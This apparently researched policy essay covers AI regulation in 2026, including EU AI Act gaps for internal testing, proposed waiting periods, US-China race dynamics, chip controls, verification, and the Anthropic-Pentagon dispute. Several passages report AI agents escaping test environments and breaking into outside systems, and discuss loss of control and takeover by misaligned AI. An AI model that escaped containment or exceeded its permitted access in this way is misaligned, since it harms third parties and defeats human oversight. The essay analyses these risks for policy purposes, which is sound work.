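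The Commission has other arguments. The Act's duties for models with systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, including development before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could therefore count as failures of risk assessment. This argument is strongest for a model the company later sells in Europe. Pistillo also argues that using a model inside a company can bring the model under the Act, unless the company developed and uses it solely for scientific research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns companies not to assume that a model they keep to themselves is outside the Act. However, Pistillo thinks testing before internal use is probably exempt, and the Act covers a provider's own use "in the Union", which may not include use in a San Francisco office.

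The exemption therefore probably covers the tests themselves, but whether it covers damage outside the test environment is open to dispute. The Commission began asking frontier developers about cybersecurity and safety in August, and later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The questions cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations might open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. By January, nearly six months will have passed since the first disclosure, long enough for two new models at Anthropic's earlier pace.

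Staff shortages add to the delay. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement of the AI Act began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission's independent scientific advisers have warned that many incidents may go unreported.

Older and more general laws had fewer problems with scope. A legal non-profit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's computer crime law, which forbids breaking into computers, whoever or whatever does it. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit, and a court may agree. But the claim does not depend on whether the model was on the market. New AI products are therefore less likely to make such a law obsolete, though it applies only after a break-in.

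### Thresholds and updatable rules

Lawmakers can save time by setting a threshold in advance, so that existing duties apply to new models as soon as they cross it. The EU and the American states base theirs on the amount of computing power used in training, which a company can calculate before anyone has tested the model. A threshold based on capability would track the danger more closely, but the regulator would first need a test still difficult enough to measure new models' capabilities.

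Computing power becomes a worse measure of a model's capability as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given capability halved each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2028. It would be just as dangerous but fall well below the American threshold. The EU has partly allowed for this. *Open source and AI*, by inno3, explains that the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is only a presumption, so the Commission can exempt a model above it or include one below it.

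In *AI Doesn't Need a Regulator, It Needs a Referee*, Congressman Sam Liccardo proposes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation identify the industry's best safety practices for each type of risk. A model that met them would gain protection from liability under state law for that risk. As companies improved, the Center would raise the standard without a new vote in Congress.

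This would keep the rules current, but only relative to what companies already do. If every company contained its agents poorly, the best of them would still earn protection. Companies in a race to the bottom would also be setting their own standard. A regulator that can update rules therefore also needs the power to demand more than anyone in the industry has yet achieved.

A law also needs something to measure. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised for specifying preemption far more fully than its tests, thresholds or assessors. Congress could pass such a framework quickly and still leave regulators with nothing to enforce for years. Frequent changes to the rules can also delay compliance, because a company that expects a rule to change next year may put off complying with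 this year's version. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the AI Act as a space for continual experiment, and therefore less stable.

### What Amodei proposed in November

Anthropic's position changed quickly in 2026. In June it called for binding safety tests, and by 30 November Amodei was asking for a speed limit. The November essay outlines a law with five elements.

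| Element | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by government agencies or outside organisations they license |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access for outsiders, who check that safeguards are adequate and work as described |
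| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve future ones |
| Pacing | Limits on models that reach set levels of capability without matching progress in safety and security |

The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two more conditions from Amodei, that states should be free to go further than the federal law in most areas and that compliance should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. The second condition conflicts with Liccardo's plan.

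The outline starts with training and internal use, so it covers the months that a test before release would miss. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the first three elements on behalf of the AI Futures Project. Lifland expects disputes over blocking models, because nobody can yet measure the models' risks well, but would still rather have the government decide than the companies.

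Embedded evaluators suit a fast-moving industry because they work to the company's timetable. They can watch a training run in progress, and before a cybersecurity test they could check that the model has no route to the internet. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some since September. But evaluators can't stop a problem just by seeing it. A company that hosts them voluntarily can restrict what they see or ask them to leave, and evaluators who share an office with the staff for months may come to share their assumptions. A legal right of access and a duty to report to a regulator would help with both problems. Evaluators are also scarce, so a law that put ten in every frontier company might take them from the agencies that have to read their reports.

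### What a waiting period would buy

Amodei's speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Companies already use models to write code and filter data for their successors, so a ban would be hard to define. Amodei would instead slow each round of improvement and let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day wait could also grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

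Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement does not confirm that model. Lifland also describes the uncertainty as high.

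These delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. They may even be overestimates, because Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could avoid Amodei's rule by making many small upgrades, none significant alone. Lifland would prefer a longer wait and a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research.

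The wait looks more useful as time for testing than as a way to slow development. Testers who now get days would have two or three months before a company could use the model to develop its successor. That is nearly all of the 12 weeks between releases in 2025, so a company could clear each model for research at about the time it launched the next. The wait depends on the other parts of the outline, though, because it would do little good if nobody ran tests during it or if a failed test had no consequences.

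Congress would still have to pass these measures. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter calling on frontier companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework with outside verification, because AI is developing so quickly. The letter describes such an agreement as an addition to legislation. Antitrust law could make it risky for companies to sign.

### The danger of fast rules

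Critics of hurried legislation say that it locks mistakes into law, and the history of the EU's AI Act supports them. If the EU had passed the Commission's 2021 proposal within a year, the Act would have had no rules for general-purpose models, because the Commission wrote the proposal before ChatGPT came out. The slow negotiations gave legislators time to notice the omission.

But the same slow process produced the testing exemption, which looked sensible until agents began to escape. Legislators won't find every mistake before a law passes, however long they take, so it matters how quickly they can correct one afterwards. The Digital Omnibus took eight months even though much of European industry wanted it. Companies would probably fight an amendment that extended the Act to their tests, so it could take much longer.

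Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong. By that standard, legislators can quickly set a waiting period. If 60 days proves unnecessary, the agency can shorten it, and research will have been delayed by some weeks. They should be slower to write a particular test or computing threshold into a statute, where only another vote can change it. Waiting for better evidence also carries a risk, since nobody can undo a large enough accident in the meantime.

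Even a rule that is legally easy to amend can become hard to change. Licensed auditors would come to depend on the fees, and companies that had already paid to comply might want newer rivals to do the same. An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider the rule, but it would also let lobbyists plan their campaigns around that date.

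## Does rivalry between the United States and China rule out restraint?

A mandatory wait before developers could use a new model to help build the next one would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Opponents of nearly every plan to slow AI development raise this objection. At a White House summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The argument that "if we slow down, China wins" rests on four premises.

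1. A lead in AI is decisive, so the country that gets there first can dominate the other.
2. China would not slow down, whatever the United States did.
3. Nobody could verify restraint, so a Chinese promise would be worth little.
4. Losing to China is worse than an accident that harms both countries.

The argument is much weaker if any one of these is false. If a lead is not decisive, for example, a country that delays briefly might lose some sales and influence but would not be at another's mercy.

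### How fear of an accident changes the game

The rivalry has features of a security dilemma, in which one state takes steps to protect itself, others cannot tell whether those steps are defensive, and they respond in kind until everyone is less safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI makes this worse. Inspectors can count planes and missiles but not AI capability, and tests of it are imprecise, so two governments can look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead.

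Supporters of racing usually claim that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Whether this describes AI depends on how bad an accident would be compared with losing the race.

Suppose a government values victory at 10, defeat at −10 and a continued balance at 0. If only one country races, it wins unless there is an accident, which has a 15% chance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries choosing between a race and a pause, uses this figure for the catastrophic risk of racing. If both race, suppose the chance of an accident rises to 25% and each is otherwise equally likely to win. The table shows one government's expected payoff for three views of how bad an accident would be for it.

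| Outcome | Accident costs 10 | Accident costs 70 | Accident costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country races | 7 | −2 | −6.5 |
| Only the rival races | −10 | −19 | −23.5 |
| Both race | −2.5 | −17.5 | −25 |

When an accident is no worse than defeat, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a government gets 7 by racing and 0 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets −2.5 by racing and −10 by holding back. When the harm from an accident is 70, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which holding back is better if the rival does the same and racing is slightly better if it doesn't. A government should then hold back if it sees at least a 43% chance that its rival will. When the harm is 100, holding back is better whatever the rival does, because the danger added by a second racer outweighs its chance of winning.

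Both governments have to see the danger, though. Suppose one accepts that an accident would mean a loss of 70 but thinks the chance of one is only 5% if it races alone. It then expects to gain 6 by racing against a restrained rival. Officials can therefore agree that losing control of AI would be a disaster and still race because they think it unlikely.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a similar argument in stages. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They lower the payoff when both race to 1, because a race leaves less time for safety research and for political responses. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation has benefits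 of its own, which turns the game into a stag hunt.

The last change matters more than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest. They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy once racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3. But with those payoffs, racing is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races. Their conclusion therefore depends on real gains from cooperation, or on racing alone being somewhat more dangerous than their third table implies. They warn that the numbers only rank the outcomes.

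Each government's knowledge of the other may matter as much as its own aims. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study how states invest in safety when they are unsure of their rivals' capabilities. Better information can make a race safer or more dangerous. The race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled is most dangerous when it is close, so a state can become more cautious if it learns that its rival is far behind, or more reckless if it learns that the rival is catching up. An intelligence report that exaggerated China's progress would therefore do harm even if nothing in China had changed.

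### Is a lead decisive?

Many people who favour racing expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control of everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that very advanced AI might give its owner this power over a country with only today's models, but they doubt it would do so over a country only slightly behind. If AI progresses through a series of levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

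Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give reasons to expect the follower to stay close behind the leader. Copying is usually easier than inventing, and a company can train its model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Spies can steal a model's weights. On a five-level security scale, where level 5 can withstand the most determined attacks by well-resourced states, they put AI companies at about level 2 or 3. A government that feared permanent subordination could also sabotage its rival's data centres. And military power depends on large numbers of weapons, which take time to manufacture.

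The best reply is that AI may soon speed up its own development so much that a small lead becomes a large one. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, which gives this some support. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a country six months ahead has models that can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's models can. If it doubles every three and a half months, the same lead lets them complete tasks about 3.3 times as long.

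Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a country can't use its AI to dominate anyone unless it controls that AI, and that a sudden acceleration makes losing control more likely. That is a good reason to fear the acceleration, but it doesn't show that the leader would fail. A lead of a few months does not look decisive today, but it could become decisive if AI research were fully automated, which is also when a mistake would be hardest to correct.

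### Would China refuse to slow down?

Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, who concluded that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced models, that researchers still moved between countries, and that anyone could download many leading models.

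This evidence is weaker than it looks. Much of it comes from before AI progress sped up in 2026, and a government can hide its plans. Open models may also be a competitive strategy, since a company that is behind can win users by giving its model away. Chinese companies plainly compete to build better models, but it is uncertain whether their government would sacrifice safety to reach superintelligence first.

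*‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi called for safeguards and human control of AI at the September summit, while Trump resisted limits. A country that is behind in AI has a reason to want the leading country to slow down, so Xi's call is weak evidence that China would slow down too. However, the same reason could make China willing to accept a limit on both countries.

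American policy may also affect whether China races. If Washington declares a race, Beijing has more reason to believe it must race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. Supporters of racing may find this unsatisfying, since that case worries them most. In the table above, whether a country should race in that case depends on how much harm an accident would do.

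### Defeat or a shared accident

Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" of being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI altogether. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but neither country wins if control of AI is lost. They quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable.

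A technical solution to alignment would not remove all of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe, and only a takeover by misaligned AI depends mainly on alignment failing. A small group could use an obedient AI to seize power. A frightened rival could attack before the leading country's AI was ready. A series of disruptions could overwhelm institutions. Competition could also lead people to hand over control in steps that each seemed reasonable. Even a country that won the race would have to avoid these catastrophes for years afterwards.

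Some people reject the comparison because they think defeat could be nearly as bad. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, feared that superintelligence would let a dictatorship make itself permanent. Rendall and colleagues call that fear reasonable but observe that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home.

People can judge a particular delay without settling whether losing to China or a shared catastrophe would be worse, if they know how much the delay would change the chance of each. Suppose a six-month slowdown raised the probability of losing to China from 20% to 25% and cut the probability of a shared catastrophe from 15% to 10%. The slowdown would be worthwhile to anyone who thought the catastrophe worse than defeat. If it cut the probability of catastrophe by only one percentage point, the catastrophe would have to be more than five times as bad as defeat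 to justify it. Nobody has reliable figures for either change.

### The case for keeping a lead

Aschenbrenner's case for racing is partly about safety. He argued in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals could use some of its lead to work on alignment when the danger is greatest, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A country only just ahead would have no time to spare for that work.

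This is the strongest argument on that side, and it fits Armstrong's finding that a bigger lead makes a race safer. Progress in AI can also help safety research directly, because researchers learn more from studying powerful models than weak ones and can use the powerful ones as assistants. Slowing all AI development would therefore slow some safety research.

Rendall and colleagues question the steps that follow, which assume that China would not attack first and that the United States could then persuade or force it to accept American terms without unbearable losses. The plan also assumes that American leaders would want to use their lead to improve safety, although the Trump administration had shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

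Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives. Much safety research also consists of finding out whether a model is too dangerous to use, which is of little value to a country that would use it anyway.

A lead therefore allows the leader to slow down without falling behind, but does not ensure that it will. Anthropic has promised to delay a dangerous model if the company is well ahead, but the United States government has made no comparable commitment. Anyone who defends racing as a way to gain time for safety should be able to say how large a lead would be enough and who would then order the slowdown.

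### Policy in Washington and Beijing

The White House titled its main AI policy document *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" and promises to remove regulatory barriers. It proposes steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. It also recommends testing frontier models for national security risks and funding research on how to understand and control them. The plan presents these measures as part of winning, and does not specify when a risk would justify slowing down.

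China has binding rules on AI, but their main purpose is to control what services offer to the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. They must also keep forbidden political content out of the answers. The measures exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. They are stricter than American law about what a chatbot says, but they leave much the same gap for internal models that has been a problem in Europe.

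The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document from September 2025, lists loss of human control as a risk. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These partnerships could spread safety standards, but they also win China customers and diplomatic support. Neither China nor the United States has a policy that limits how fast its companies may develop AI.

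### Do chip controls buy time?

Export controls are government limits on selling or giving access to goods abroad. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. These controls appeal to people who want the United States to lead in AI because they slow China without requiring American companies to go faster.

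Washington has not applied its chip export controls consistently. In December 2025, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see such exceptions as a sign that the United States has not fully committed to a race. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not being shipped in September 2026.

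Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day.

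The rule could matter a great deal. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, unnamed sources told *The Business Times* in November. Companies that want help from their government have a reason to exaggerate such effects, and a model that takes twice as long to develop may be a bigger improvement over the previous one. Even so, the estimate suggests foreign chips still matter to one of China's strongest developers.

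Controls could give American companies time to pause for safety without losing their lead. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and the controls halve their pace. After a year, they would be 12 months behind. American companies could then stop for six months and still be nine months ahead. If American companies keep going at full speed, though, the controls would extend their lead without adding any time for safety.

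In early December 2026 the best openly available models were Chinese, and they were some months behind the best American models. That gap doesn't show whether four years of export controls worked, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Critics can say the controls have failed to keep China far behind, and supporters can reply that without them there might be no gap at all. The American lead may also be larger than released models suggest, because the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released.

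Asia Times reports that many Chinese commentators think more controls will push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. These commentators have an interest in saying that American pressure does not work, but a company that cannot buy chips does have more reason to use domestic ones and to copy or steal American models. Building a competitive chip industry takes years, so the controls probably delay Chinese companies more at first than later.

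Export controls may also somewhat reduce the United States' influence over a future agreement. American regulators could require exported chips to report their location or the kind of work they do, but could not require this of chips that China designed and made itself. The controls are therefore most useful for safety if the United States uses the next few years to slow down or negotiate. So far, American companies have mostly used their lead to keep advancing, with Anthropic's six-week delay a small exception.

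### What the two governments have agreed

AI came up at the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026, but Stan notes that the two sides signed nothing on it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the Board of Trade created at the time appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which leaves out AI, advanced chips and export controls. Officials held the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Chinese state media called the wider economic talks candid and constructive (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

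The visit produced the first written commitments. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text beside the Chinese one. The two texts match closely on AI. Later claims about the November talks are based on statements by officials and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What the two sides agreed or discussed | Evidence |
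|---|---|---|
| 25–26 September | A dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meeting again in November | Written statements by both governments |
| 25–26 September | A communication channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments |
| 10 November | Sharing methods for testing advanced models before release | Prepared remarks by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who said he expected it |
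| 19 November | "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Press reports of the Shenzhen talks |
| 20 November | Human involvement in all military decisions that use AI | Bessent's account in a television interview |

Even the written texts differ slightly. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", which the White House said both leaders had agreed to use, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's list uses "AI" throughout.

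The November items are much less certain. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without discussing what it meant. The statement about military decisions comes from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC after returning from China (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America noted that it appeared in no written statement from the talks, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

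The incident channel is the most useful of these commitments because it addresses the security dilemma directly. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank. Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack. Washington could call promptly to explain what had happened and help the bank stop the agent. The call would be credible only if the two sides had already agreed who would make it and what evidence they would share.

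EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government might also hesitate to report an accident if doing so would reveal a secret model or embarrass a national champion. A practice alert would test the channel without requiring either side to admit an accident.

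None of this slows AI development, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow it. But if the two countries shared their testing methods, they would come closer to agreeing on which models are dangerous. They would need that agreement before they could set a joint limit.

### How a slowdown could be verified

To verify a slowdown, each government would need to know where the other's advanced chips were and how they were being used, and to detect violations early enough to respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* showed that a pact between companies can survive a short delay in detecting cheating but not a long one, and the same logic applies to states.

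Large training runs are the easiest activity to find. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws, would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw about 45 megawatts. Satellites can find buildings and power equipment on that scale without the other country's permission.

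They cannot see what the chips are computing. A government could learn more from chip sales records, inspectors, or devices that record how much work a group of chips has done, each more intrusive than the last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the central technical problem is proving that a country has complied without revealing its secrets. Researchers have proposed solutions, including special hardware, but the United States and China have not agreed to use any of them. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept outside access to model weights, which would rule out the simplest kind of inspection.

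A cap on the size of training runs would be much easier to verify than a waiting period before a model may be used for AI research. Large training runs occupy many connected chips for a long time. The waiting period is harder to check because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to run research agents, so inspectors would have to know what the model was working on. A first agreement would therefore probably cover large training runs, even though automated research may be the bigger danger.

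Better algorithms would gradually weaken such an agreement, just as they weaken the computing thresholds in existing laws. If the computing needed for a given task halved every year, then in five years 1,000 chips could do what takes 32,000 today, and they would be far easier to hide. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap, and eventually it would affect ordinary businesses and universities.

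Even perfect verification would only reveal cheating, and someone would still have to respond to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for enforcement beyond severe economic sanctions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest deterrence, with each country threatening to sabotage any project that seemed close to giving the other control. Deterrence needs less trust than a treaty but just as much knowledge of the other side's projects, since a government that misjudged what was happening in a data centre might attack it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether such a regime would be safer than a race.

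The two countries can take some steps without verification. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States was safer if Soviet weapons had these locks. Similarly, each country would benefit if the other controlled its AI better, so either could publish methods for containing agents or detecting deception without asking for anything in return. It would have to choose the methods carefully, because one that makes a model more obedient can also make it more useful to an army.

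## What do wars and security crises do to AI safety rules?

The rivalry between the United States and China may last for decades, so governments have time to plan for it. A crisis is a short period in which a government sees an immediate threat, such as a war or a large attack, and acts within days or weeks. In a crisis, officials have less time to consult, and courts and legislatures are more inclined to trust them.

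One hypothesis is that crises lead governments to drop safeguards, because anything that slows the response looks dangerous. The Patriot Act, which widened the American government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The opposing hypothesis is that crises create the will to make rules that had seemed unnecessary or impossible. Chatham House relies on this second hypothesis when it doubts that durable AI governance will come without a crisis.

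### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented case in AI is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

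In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. An agency that kept a promise to obey the law could still buy location records on millions of people, far more than its staff could read, and use a model to turn them into a profile of each person.

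The department held that military decisions belong to the government, not a supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. A commander under attack might not have time to call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly objects to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a vital AI model reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

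On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went much further, giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the new terms or be designated a "supply chain risk", a label meant to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

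Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael was still emailing Amodei about the contract, writing that "we are very close here".

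### Two courts, two answers

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The orders of 27 February and the designation under a defence procurement law | The designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security |
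| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the measures were illegal | 25 September: the designation was legal, by two votes to one |
| Practical effect | Ended the government-wide ban and the contractors' boycott | Lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it |

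Lin found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond first. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once it was on the department's systems, and that the department and its contractors tested each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and that Hegseth had no legal authority for the boycott.

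The appeals court gave more weight to the department's distrust. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. The fear had some basis, because tests cannot rule out hidden behaviour in a model. But that is true of every company's models, and a supplier planning sabotage would probably not raise its objections openly first. The government also kept seeking Anthropic's help. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, around April.

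On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the lawsuit as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

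A victory may come too late for the department to return to Claude. By September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In mid-October Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the military software company Palantir, said Claude had already been replaced with no effect on operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. As a major contractor, Palantir is well placed to know, though it has a reason to make the switch sound easy.

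### What the war changed

The D.C. Circuit's order of 8 April in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) is the clearest evidence that a war affected the outcome. The judges accepted that Anthropic had raised substantial challenges and would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They still refused to suspend the designation, because doing so would make the military prolong its dealings with an unwanted supplier "in the middle of a significant ongoing military conflict", which they did not name.

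The judges weighed a financial risk to one company against the danger of interfering in military operations. That comparison left out the harm that Anthropic's two limits were meant to prevent. In peacetime the company might have won a suspension, which would have required the department to keep working with it while the case continued. Instead, the department had more than five months to replace Claude before the main ruling.

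In his memo recommending the designation, Michael had also cited the fighting, complaining that Anthropic's leaders had questioned how the military used Claude "during a time of active military operations". Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department he did not object to it. A supplier that asks how its product performed would normally seem careful, but Michael held the question against Anthropic because it came during a war.

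However, the dispute began before the war. The department first asked for unrestricted use while discussing a new platform for Claude, and on 9 January Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. So the fighting strengthened an existing policy, a smaller effect than the first hypothesis predicts. Other wars may have weakened limits on military AI too, but armies keep many of their rules secret, and evidence as direct as a court order is rare.

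The dispute also showed that one company's limits achieve little when the buyer has alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on classified networks, according to a June White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The fact sheet does not list the companies or the terms. If officials followed Hegseth's January instruction, all eight accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused.

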